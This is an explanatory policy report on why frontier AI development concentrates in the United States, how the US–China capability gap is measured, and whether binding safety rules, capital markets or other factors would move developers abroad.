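# Why frontier AI is built where it is, and whether binding safety rules would move it

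## The claim that rules drive AI companies abroad, and how to test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write text, program computers and answer questions in almost any field. Companies that train these models are called frontier developers. Training and running the models takes enormous computing power, or compute, from data centres full of specialised chips. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Most leading frontier developers are American. China has the second most, and every other country is far behind.

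A binding safety rule is a legal duty, with penalties, on how a developer trains, tests, secures or releases a frontier model. For example, a rule might require developers to check before release whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or to guard the finished model against theft. A company's own promise to do these things does not count, because the company can drop it.

A common objection to binding safety rules is that they drive AI development abroad. Developers have to pay people to run the tests, write up the results and answer the regulator. This also takes time, which may matter more than the money because a model can fall behind its rivals within months. A developer under the rule therefore earns less, or releases later, than one outside it. Investors then put their money elsewhere, researchers follow the money and the machines, and the country loses the industry.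 If all that happens, the rule fails even as a safety measure, since developers still build the models where the rule doesn't apply.

### What the companies told governments

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what an American "AI Action Plan" should contain. The request was slanted, since one stated purpose of the plan was to spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". NITRD, the federal computing-research programme that helped run the consultation, has published 10,068 responses.

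OpenAI (2025) answered with a list of China's strategic advantages, including "regulatory arbitrage", which means gaining from a difference between two sets of rules. It argued that American states could enforce the AI laws they were drafting more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones. It counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and asked for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones. Under its proposal, companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models. Its example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

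Google (2025) made the same argument in broader terms in its response to the White House request. It wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of the global competition over AI, and that policymakers had too often ignored the harm done by "misguided regulation". Google, too, wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

In making these arguments, neither company estimated the cost of complying with any particular rule. Both also named limits on growth unrelated to safety law. Google described a possible lack of new energy supply as "the core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term, and asked for help in recruiting foreign experts. In October OpenAI (2025) welcomed the finished Action Plan for recognising that the American lead depends on chips, data, talent and energy. These are lobbying documents, and a company has good reason to overstate the harm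 from a rule it does not want, although it also knows its own costs better than any outsider. The submissions are therefore a good guide to what the companies claim, but testing the claim requires other evidence.

### Relocation, leakage and missing entry

The claim that rules drive AI companies abroad conflates three outcomes that can occur separately. Relocation means that a company moves its legal seat, staff or compute to another country. Leakage means that activity shifts to foreign rivals although no company moves. For example, if a rule delays an American developer's model by three months, some of its customers might sign up with a Chinese developer. Missing entry means that a rule keeps someone from founding a company they would otherwise have founded in the country.

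The arbitrage passage in OpenAI's submission describes leakage, in which Chinese companies gain because they escape a burden that American companies bear. It does not describe any developer leaving California. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the fullest attack on this line of argument, paraphrases the passage as a warning that AI development will move to places with minimal oversight, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made there. Among the American submissions that Abiri quotes, the explicit warning about relocation comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which was concerned about a shortage of electricity when it wrote that "U.S. developers may be forced to relocate overseas".

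OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) is the plainest statement of the claim that law causes relocation. The company told the British government that investment in AI infrastructure will flow to countries whose regulation encourages AI development, and that talent will gather where the training happens. It added that a British researcher who wants to start a company will compare countries' laws and operating costs, a point about companies that never start in a country rather than companies that leave. But OpenAI was discussing copyright law, specifically whether a developer may train on protected works without the owners' permission. A company might avoid a national limit on training by training elsewhere, but moving would not help it avoid a safety rule that applies to everyone who sells a model in the country, wherever the model was trained. In the same response, OpenAI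 said that access to British researchers and engineers was part of the reason it chose Britain for its first foreign office in 2023.

The three outcomes have to be measured differently. Relocation shows up in company registers, payrolls and data-centre leases. Leakage shows up in market shares and in the capability gap between different countries' models. Missing entry leaves almost no direct evidence, so researchers have to infer it by comparing places or periods.

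They also take different amounts of pressure to trigger. A company relocates only if the rule costs it more than it would lose by working somewhere else, with other investors, fewer potential staff and perhaps less compute. A very good location can therefore keep a company even under quite a costly rule. Leakage has no such threshold, because a developer that would never consider leaving can still lose customers to a rival. A founder who has not yet hired anyone or rented an office also has little to leave behind. So a government could pass a rule that drives no company out and still lose sales or new companies to other countries.

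### Abiri's reply

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win an AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that the belief makes sense only if three assumptions all hold: the speed gained produces a lasting lead, oversight slows developers enough to matter in the race, and reaching the frontier first adds more to national security than the haste takes away. The claim that rules drive companies abroad falls under the second assumption, which he calls "low drag" and where he lists the flight of talent and capital alongside compliance costs and delay.

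Abiri's best point against the claim is that China, the supposed refuge, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Developers there must pass a security assessment before they may offer a model to the public. Baidu, one of the country's largest internet companies, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators finished theirs. A developer that loses ground to China is therefore losing it to a country that also regulates AI. But the six-month wait also shows that rules can slow companies down, and by as much as American companies say they fear. Abiri also reports that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork had a standard form. If both facts are right, the burden of a rule may depend heavily on how new it is and how well the regulator runs it.

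He argues that good regulation can speed up an industry, relying mostly on examples from finance, medicines and environmental standards, along with a survey of investors in digital assets. He grants that bad regulation does harm, and cites the American banking law that followed the 2008 crisis as an example. Little of this evidence concerns companies that train frontier models.

People also disagree about what a short lead implies. Abiri cites the Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He concludes that such a brief lead is not worth sacrificing safety for. An opponent could argue from the same numbers that if the lead is a matter of months, a rule that delays American companies by months could give it to China. Who is right depends on how much delay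 a given rule causes, which can't be inferred from the size of the gap.

### Bradford's four other causes

*The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) examines Europe, which opponents of regulation usually cite as a warning. Bradford does not dispute that European technology companies lag behind American ones. In a 2020 count, European companies made up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, and American companies made up 73%. Several scholars blame European law for this gap. Anupam Chander credits the rise of Silicon Valley partly to weak American privacy law and light liability for what users post online, and Tal Zarsky sees "an inescapable linkage" between the strictness of privacy law and the pace of innovation.

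Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, traces the gap mainly to four other things:

- The European single market is fragmented. Languages, cultures and national laws differ, so a company that has succeeded in one member state faces new costs in the next.
- Capital markets are thin. European start-ups lean on bank loans, and banks take fewer risks than venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies and expect many of them to fail.
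- Bankruptcy law is punitive. It favours creditors, and the price of failure puts people off founding risky companies.
- Recruitment of foreign talent is weak, partly for want of a common visa that would let skilled people from outside the EU move freely within it.

*Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, The Regulatory Review's summary of her article, adds two of her qualifications: the list is not complete, and digital regulation can sometimes impede innovation.

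Her first cause, fragmentation, is partly a result of regulation, because member states apply even common EU laws differently. OpenAI and Google made a similar complaint when they objected to a patchwork of US state laws. Twenty-seven versions of a mild rule may do more damage than one strict rule, in which case "regulation" is too broad a term for the suspected cause.

Complying with the GDPR, the EU's data privacy law, burdens small technology companies more than large ones. Bradford also accepts that some small companies may leave the market or "never enter the market in the first place". Anyone defending the claim against her would do better to start with these companies than with the relocation of large ones.

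Her evidence concerns digital companies in general, and the laws she examines deal mostly with privacy, competition and online content. She leaves out Chinese regulation, and in 2024 she judged that it was too early for firm conclusions about AI regulation, so how well her argument fits frontier AI has to be tested. A few programmers can start a social network, but a frontier developer needs vast amounts of compute before it has anything to sell, which could make capital matter more than it does in her account and personal bankruptcy matter less. Compute is not among her four causes, although the companies put chips and energy near the top of their own lists. The laws also differ in how they affect revenue. A privacy law can restrict the data an advertising company relies on to make money, whereas a duty to test a model before release leaves the developer's source of revenue intact. Economists'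 findings about the GDPR, whether they show costs or little harm, may therefore be a poor guide to the costs of a safety rule.

### Three tests for a proposed cause

A simple comparison of the United States with the EU cannot decide between these accounts, because the two differ in privacy law, markets, capital, bankruptcy and visas all at once. Zarsky can attribute the whole gap between 73% and 4% in the platform figures to privacy law, while Bradford can attribute most of it to the other four factors. The data fit both explanations, and would fit any other division of the gap among the five causes. The causes may also compound. For example, a compliance bill that a well-funded American start-up can easily pay could bankrupt a European one that relies on a bank loan.

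That comparison alone cannot separate the candidate causes. It also helps to ask whether each one came before the lead, whether the lead varies with it across places, and whether changing it changes the outcome.

Timing is the easiest to check. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the adopted Act cannot explain why ChatGPT came from San Francisco. But companies also react to laws they see coming, and the European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, so the date of adoption is sometimes the wrong one to use. Timing does not rule out older laws. The EU's first data protection directive dates from 1995, and the American statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts dates from 1996, before either Google or Facebook existed. Timing can rule out a cause but cannot establish one, because many things about America came before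 its lead in AI.

A test that compares places needs more than two of them. If light regulation were enough to produce frontier developers, every lightly regulated country with good universities should have some. China has binding rules, and it would not be in second place if such rules were enough to prevent frontier development. Comparisons like these can show that a cause is neither necessary nor sufficient. They are much less useful for estimating the size of its effect, because so few countries have frontier developers.

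The last test is the hardest to run and the most informative. It needs a natural experiment, a change in law or circumstance that affects some firms or places but not others. Suppose one country eases its visas for engineers and a similar neighbour does not. If start-ups in the two countries had followed similar trends before the change, and those in the first country then do better, the visa change may well be the reason. Frontier AI is young and has few developers, so most such experiments come from related industries, such as biotechnology or mobile apps, and their results may not apply to AI. One result also does not cover all three outcomes. A law can deter founders without making established companies move, so evidence that it reduces entry does not show that it causes relocation.

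## Measuring where frontier AI is built

Before testing any cause, one has to settle what ties a frontier model to a country. Analysts use at least five measures:

- A count of notable models covers the significant AI models that a country's institutions release in a year.
- A performance comparison sets each country's best model against the others on the same tests or in the same vote.
- The legal seat is the country where the developer has its registered office.
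- The location of research staff is where the people who design and train the models work.
- Ownership goes by the country of whoever controls the developer.

The choice of measure hardly matters for most developers. OpenAI is American and DeepSeek is Chinese on any of these measures. But if a company's researchers work in one country for an owner in another, the country it is assigned to depends on the measure.

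### Model counts

The usual source for model counts is the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. It lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each.

The numbers come from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its staff select by hand models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attracted many citations. A model counts towards a country's total if at least one author of the paper introducing it works for an institution based there, so a model with authors at institutions in two countries can count twice.

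The count gives every model on the list equal weight. LG AI Research, part of the Korean electronics group, had four notable models in 2025, as many as DeepSeek, though DeepSeek came far closer to the frontier.

Counts of people have a similar weakness. According to Stanford HAI, the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, while Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head. Neither Switzerland nor Singapore has a frontier developer. The figures cover everyone in the field, only a small share of whom train frontier models.

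### The gap between the best models

Stanford also published the best-known performance figure. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, and Stanford HAI concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

The 2.7% comes from the Arena, the ranking by users' votes that Abiri also cites. Users see two anonymous answers to their question and pick the one they prefer, and the Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a gap of 39 points. By mid-November both countries had new top models. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's report on the weekly ranking, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 22nd with 1,488, again 39 points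 behind.

On the standard chess scale, a 39-point lead means the stronger model wins about 56% of the votes between the two. This win rate is more useful than calling the lead 2.7%, because the scale has no natural zero. If the Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6%, but the predicted votes would stay the same.

The gap is much wider on a capability index, which scores models on tasks with right answers or fixed marking rules. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, published a new version of its index in October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, the highest of any open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), though Moonshot had only announced the release of the files and not yet published them. The 12-point difference is about a fifth of the leader's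 score.

In the previous version of the index, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model was only 3 points. The company has since replaced several tests with harder ones, and 60% of the new index is based on private questions or withheld answers, which developers can't train on. Much of the apparent American lead therefore depends on the choice of tests. On a set of scientific research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and the best American model 63%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test carried over from the old version, Kimi scored highest of all the models tested.

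The Arena probably shows a smaller gap partly because many everyday questions are too easy to distinguish two strong models. Voters also reward tone and layout. Research by Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, suggests that developers can improve their rank by adapting to the platform, for example by testing several variants of a model before listing one.

The November results for American models show how far preference and ability can diverge. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in the Arena, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports the same models' scores on 206 difficult professional tasks, from chip design to law. Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% and Carbon 10.9%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%.

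Safety measures can lower a model's score on tests of this kind without making the model less able. Fable and Astra have filters that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, and each blocked task counts as a failure.

### The lag in months

Percentage gaps measured on different scales can't be compared. Bloomberg Intelligence put the AI gap between the US and China at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's figure for one month of that previous year was 2.7%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3% and also called it the lowest on record.

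Many analysts therefore measure the gap as the time since American models reached the level of the best Chinese model. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the lag stayed between four and 14 months.

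Estimates from 2026 fall mostly within the lower half of that range. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at cybersecurity skills. It found that the leading Chinese open-weight models matched American models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. A Mozilla report put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

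The newest figure, from 27 November 2026, is higher. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may fall "up to nine months" behind, and linked this to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a better one). The figure is an upper limit rather than an average.

Headlines fluctuate more than these estimates. On 17 July, after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), based partly on Kimi overtaking Anthropic's former flagship model in the Arena. A week later, Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported an American and British test of hacking ability in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%.

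The estimated lag also depends on how a gap in scores is converted into months. Developers release models every few months, so a Chinese model almost never has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to handle this: count from the American model with the nearest lower score, count from the one with the nearest higher score, or fit smooth lines through both countries' results. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has about 139 points on Epoch's index. Its lag is a little over four months if counted from OpenAI's o1-mini, which reached 137 in September 2024, but about one month if counted from OpenAI's o1, which reached 143 that December.

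The gap is also harder to measure in months because the frontier doesn't move at a steady speed. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right if American models have recently improved faster than the trend. In that case, the frontier passed the level of today's open models four months ago, but open models would need nearly seven months to reach today's frontier at the usual speed.

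A fair estimate of the lag in late 2026 is four to nine months. The lower figures come mostly from open-weight models and broad public tests, while the harder private tests suggest the true lag is in the upper half of that range.

### A London laboratory with an American owner

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Google has owned it since 2014. DeepMind's researchers work in London, California and several other places. Whether Gemini counts as British or American therefore depends on whether the measure is the developer's headquarters, its owner or where its researchers work.

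Even Epoch's own tables differ in how they assign Gemini models to countries. One lists the 2025 models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, and a later one lists Gemini 3.5 Flash under the United States alone. Stanford HAI credits Google, including DeepMind, with 12 notable models in 2025 but credits Britain with only one in total, so it counted at most one of Google's 12 as British.

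Suppose that all 12 came from DeepMind and that Britain's single model was someone else's. Counting by legal seat would then move 12 models across the Atlantic:

| DeepMind counted by | Notable models, 2025 | Arena, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | US 50, UK 1 | An American model is first, 39 points above the best Chinese one |
| Legal seat | US 38, UK 13 | A British model is first, and the best American one is 23 points above the best Chinese one |
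| Research staff | Depends on who built each model | Depends on who built Gemini 4 Carbon |

If DeepMind's models were counted by its London headquarters, Britain would have more than twice as many notable models as South Korea and would rank third in the world. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, but this too depends on counting DeepMind as American. In late 2025, DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 152.

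A move would also affect the measures differently. If Google transferred every London researcher to California because of a British law, Britain would lose one of the world's leading laboratories, but a count by owner would not change. If Google moved only the registered office, the count by seat would change even though no researchers had moved.

### Common errors

Notable models are often mistaken for frontier models, which exaggerates how much frontier work is done in China and, even more, in smaller countries. Counting notable models, China has 30 to America's 50, or 60% as many, but no Chinese model held the top position on Epoch's index at any time from 2023 to the end of 2025. France had a notable model in 2025, but in March 2026 the best model from Mistral, its leading developer, was 87 points below the top of the Arena and 48 below the best Chinese model.

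Data centres should also be compared by their total computing capacity rather than their number. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. But most data centres have little to do with frontier AI, and those that do differ enormously in size. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. A data centre's location also doesn't show where the researchers are, since a team in London can train a model on machines in another country.

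Unreleased models are harder to account for because outsiders rarely know what a developer has. An online comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, gives an example from the spring of 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April, and it slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Judged by those releases, China was less than two months behind. But Anthropic was already running a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, and the commenter estimates that counting it would put the lag at about six months. This is one person's rough estimate, and it assumes that Moonshot released its own model almost as soon as it was finished.

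### The measure to use for a safety rule

The best single measure for judging a safety rule is how many months one country's models lag behind another's on a capability index made up mostly of private tests, with each model assigned to the country where its research staff work. The main harm developers fear from such a rule is delay, which is also measured in months, so the two can be compared directly. Delaying every American release by three months would use up a third of a nine-month lead, but three quarters of a four-month lead.

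Assigning models to countries by where the staff work reveals relocation that assigning them by ownership would miss. It also fits what a country stands to lose, since skills and jobs move with the researchers. However, the data are poor because developers seldom publish how many people from each office worked on a model. For a company like DeepMind, an analyst may have to split the credit between countries or give the result both ways.

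The analyst should choose the index and the method of conversion before the rule takes effect, because a new set of tests can quadruple the gap, as it did at Artificial Analysis. It also helps to record both when the developer finished each model and when customers could use it. If a rule makes American companies hold finished models back for testing, the lag by release date will shrink even though their researchers are as far ahead as before. The analyst should use release dates to estimate how many customers might switch to a Chinese developer, and completion dates to judge whether the United States has lost any ability to build frontier AI.

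## Testing the capital explanation

A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a frontier model before it earns any revenue. Access to capital is therefore an obvious possible explanation for why most of this work happens in the United States, and Bradford lists thin capital markets among Europe's weaknesses. But investors are also drawn to companies that are already ahead, so the huge American investment totals could be a result of the country's lead as well as a cause of it.

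### How a frontier developer raises money

Most independent developers start with money from venture capital funds, which make their profit on the few companies whose value multiplies. A company that does well sells more shares in later rounds, usually at a higher price. According to Stanford HAI, in 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. In September 2025 Mistral announced a €1.7 billion round, including €1.3 billion from ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for chip factories. In February 2026 OpenAI announced another $110 billion and Anthropic another $30 billion.

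Few venture funds can supply such sums. OpenAI's $110 billion came from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank. Amazon is a hyperscaler, a company that owns very large cloud data centres. Amazon and Nvidia also gain as suppliers, because OpenAI spends much of what it raises on cloud services and chips. Google DeepMind needs no outside investors, since Google funds it with profits from other products. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, funds its AI team in the same way.

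Bank loans suit this business badly. A bank earns only interest if the borrower succeeds and can lose the whole loan if the borrower fails. If a developer has an even chance of failing with nothing left to seize, a bank would have to charge 108% interest to match the 4% it could earn safely elsewhere. Half of such loans would be lost, so each of the others would have to return 2.08 times the amount lent. A shareholder can accept the same odds because the shares of a successful developer may rise twentyfold. A developer also has little to offer as security, since its researchers can resign and its model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better one.

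Lenders are more willing to finance data centres, which come with land, chips and often a tenant on a long lease. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million from a group of banks for a data centre near Paris.

A developer can also sell shares on a stock exchange. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax did this in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised roughly $600 million each. Anthropic was preparing its own listing in October.

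### Why the United States has more risk capital

American pension funds supply much of the country's venture capital, largely because of a regulatory change in 1979. A federal law of 1974 required pension managers to invest as a "prudent man" would. Many managers thought this ruled out young companies, and they could be personally liable for breaking the rule. In 1979 the Department of Labor explained that it would judge prudence across the whole portfolio, so a fund could put a small share of its money into risky companies. The economists Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner found that investors put $424 million into new American venture funds in 1978, and 15% of it came from pension funds. In 1986 the total was more than $4 billion, and pension funds supplied over half. Congress had also cut the tax on capital gains in 1978, so the pension rule doesn't explain all of the growth.

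Much of Europe has less pension money to invest because Germany, France and Italy pay most pensions out of current workers' contributions rather than accumulated savings. The Netherlands and Denmark have big pension funds, but a Dutch fund can invest in a Californian venture fund as easily as in a European one.

Venture funds also need a way to sell their shares. Many investors in American stock markets will buy shares in a young technology company, even one that is losing money. In March 2025 CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI, raised $1.5 billion in a listing that valued it at $23 billion. Large technology companies are the other main buyers. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license its technology.

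These large companies also build for themselves. In mid-2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend $85 billion that year on capital projects, mostly servers and data centres. That is about four times what private investors put into all of Europe's AI companies that year.

### What the investment totals include

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. California alone received $218 billion. The table shows Stanford HAI's investment figures beside its count of notable models.

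| | Private AI investment, 2025 | Newly funded AI companies | Notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 1,953 | 50 |
| Europe | $20.9 billion | 639 | 2 |
| China | $12.4 billion | 161 | 30 |
| South Korea | $1.8 billion | 59 | 5 |

Outside the United States, private investment hardly matches the number of notable models produced. Europe had more private investment than China but produced two notable models to China's 30. South Korea had less than a tenth of Europe's investment and produced more models. The web summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives slightly higher counts of 59 American and 35 Chinese models, but almost the same ratio.

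Part of the reason is that the totals cover only money that outside investors put into private companies. They leave out what ByteDance, Google or South Korea's LG spend on their own research. They also leave out Chinese government guidance funds, which the state sets up both to earn a return and to promote industries it favours. Stanford HAI takes its figures from Quid, a company whose database tracks private deals but not this state money.

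Stanford HAI cites an estimate that the guidance funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. Spread evenly, the AI share comes to about $8 billion a year. Adding that to China's private total for 2025 would cut the American advantage from 23:1 to about 14:1. The true ratio could be lower, because the funds probably spent more in later years, and in March 2025 China announced a further state venture fund of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies. But much of this money goes to companies that will never train a frontier model.

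Public money makes much less difference elsewhere. The American government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, and European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in contracts, according to Stanford HAI.

The table also shows that the United States had three times as many newly funded companies as Europe but nearly 14 times as much investment. European founders can find a first investor, but they rarely find one to lead a round of a billion dollars or more, and frontier developers need several such rounds.

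### The price of a one-gigawatt campus

Developers now plan data centres by the gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A one-gigawatt campus completed in 2026 would cost about $45 billion by one estimate, including the chips. At their 2025 rate, European AI companies together would need more than two years to raise that much. American companies raised enough in 2025 for six campuses. Construction takes one to two years, so even a newcomer with the money would start well behind.

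Comparing the full price of a campus with a year's funding exaggerates the obstacle, because developers usually rent their compute. In September 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle, an American cloud company, $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, or about $13 billion a year for each gigawatt. Renting one gigawatt at this price would still take almost two thirds of Europe's annual AI investment, not including researchers' salaries.

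A successful developer can cover part of the rent for its compute from sales. By early 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion, compared with $400 million for Mistral. The leading companies' advantage is partly self-sustaining, because those with the best models earn the most and can rent the most compute for the next ones.

### How a fragmented market lowers returns

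Bradford's argument about fragmentation is partly about capital. A start-up that faces new costs in every country it enters grows more slowly and is worth less when its investors sell.

A venture fund depends on so few companies that a loss of value in one can erase its profit. Suppose a fund puts €10 million into each of 20 start-ups and only one succeeds. If the stake in that company grows to €400 million, the fund doubles its money. If fragmentation limits the stake to €200 million, the fund only gets its money back. Its investors would have done better with government bonds, and they will invest elsewhere next time. Other expenses also reduce returns, including the high cost of dismissing staff in some European countries.

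Fragmentation probably matters less for a frontier developer than for a bank or a delivery service. Mistral can sell the same model over the internet to customers in Madrid and Chicago, and OpenAI has to deal with the same 27 countries when it sells in the EU. But a European founder still has to hire staff and issue shares under one country's laws, and foreign investors may not want to pay lawyers to explain them.

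### EU Inc and the scale-up fund

To solve this legal problem, the EU has proposed EU Inc, an optional form of company that would follow one set of rules in every member state. It is also called the "28th regime" because it would exist alongside the 27 national ones. The EPP Group, the largest party group in the European Parliament, argues in *EU Inc* that founders should be able to build one company instead of 27.

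EU Inc was not yet law at the end of October 2026. National governments adopted their negotiating position on 23 October, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026). They still had to agree a text with the Parliament, where the legal affairs committee had failed to vote on the proposal, according to Euronews' *Can EU Inc still make business easier?* (2026). The dispute was over guarantees for workers, which unions and some lawmakers demanded before they would support the plan, as Euronews' *What worker guarantees do unions demand to unblock EU Inc?* (2026) reported. Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) concluded that these obstacles made adoption by the end of the year difficult.

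The EU has moved faster with public money. The Scaleup Europe Fund, managed by the Swedish investment company EQT, opened in June 2026 with up to €5 billion. It will invest €30 million to €300 million in each company (Zamfir, *Încep finanțările de câte 30-300 milioane EUR pentru companiile tech europene*, 2026). The fund is meant to keep European start-ups from having to turn to American investors because they can't find money at home (Fadilpasic, *Europe's $6B Tech Fund Just Made Its First Big Investment*, 2026). AI is only one of its fields, along with quantum computing, biotechnology, space and defence. Its first investment went to ICEYE, a Finnish company that operates radar satellites (press release, *EQT's Scaleup Europe fund makes first investment*, 2026).

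Officials are also trying to bring in pension funds. The United States did so in 1979 by changing a rule, whereas the European effort relies on a voluntary pact. The Brussels Times' *New EU investors pact seeks to unlock €20 billion for tech scale-ups* (2026) says the pact is meant to make it easier for pension funds, banks and insurers to back European venture funds. Thirteen institutions said they intended to invest, including through the Scaleup Europe Fund and the second European Tech Champions Initiative, a separate €15 billion programme. By 9 November, 14 institutions had declared plans to invest more than €8 billion, and seven governments were committing about €2 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026).

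These sums could help many ordinary technology companies, but they are small for frontier AI. The two funds' combined €20 billion would pay for about half of a one-gigawatt campus. At €300 million per company, the Scaleup Europe Fund could join a funding round led by others but could not finance a frontier developer. Even if EU Inc passes soon, it would take years to affect investors' returns.

### Is capital a cause or a result?

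The 1979 pension rule and the deep stock markets existed long before frontier AI. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and few companies outside the United States and China could have invested that much in a laboratory with so little to sell.

American AI companies attracted $757 billion in private investment from 2013 to 2025, but more than half of it arrived in the last two years, after ChatGPT had shown that people would pay for such models. From 2013 through 2024, the United States out-invested China by about 4 to 1. The ratio of 23 to 1 reflects investment made after the American lead was plain, so it can't explain how the lead began.

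The concentration in California also shows that plentiful national capital is not enough to create an AI industry. Every American state has the same pension rule and the same access to the New York stock exchanges, yet more than half of the states received less than $100 million each in 2025. Investors sent most of their money to California, where the researchers and successful companies already were.

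There is better evidence that venture capital causes innovation in general. Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner used the 1979 rule as a natural experiment in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (2000). The rule increased the supply of venture capital for reasons unrelated to any particular invention, so a later rise in patents in industries that depend on venture capital would suggest that the money helped cause it. They estimated that venture capital may have accounted for 8% of American industrial innovation from 1983 to 1992, although it was less than 3% of corporate research spending. The study covers 20 manufacturing industries and measures innovation by patents, so it is stronger evidence that venture capital increases innovation than of how large the effect is in AI.

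The main objection to the capital explanation is that investors can fund companies in other countries. SoftBank, from Japan, and MGX, from Abu Dhabi, are partners in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. American venture firms led Mistral's early rounds while its researchers stayed in Paris. Google bought DeepMind and left it in London. If Europe lacked only savings, foreign investors could make easy profits by supplying the missing money. They do supply some, but far less than they invest in California, which suggests that they expect lower returns in Europe. If so, the shortage of capital is partly a result of whatever lowers those returns, which could be market fragmentation, employment law, regulation or a lack of experienced staff.

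DeepSeek is harder to reconcile with the view that venture capital is essential. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund in Hangzhou, which had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. DeepSeek had taken no venture capital when it released its R1 model in January 2025. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) cites R1 as proof that a Chinese laboratory could match the best American ones with a fraction of the resources.

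The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, the model on which it built R1, understates the full cost. It covers only the computing time for the final run and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. DeepSeek shows that a developer can do without venture funds if it has a rich owner who is willing to take the risk. But it followed an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work, and catching up may need much less capital than leading does.

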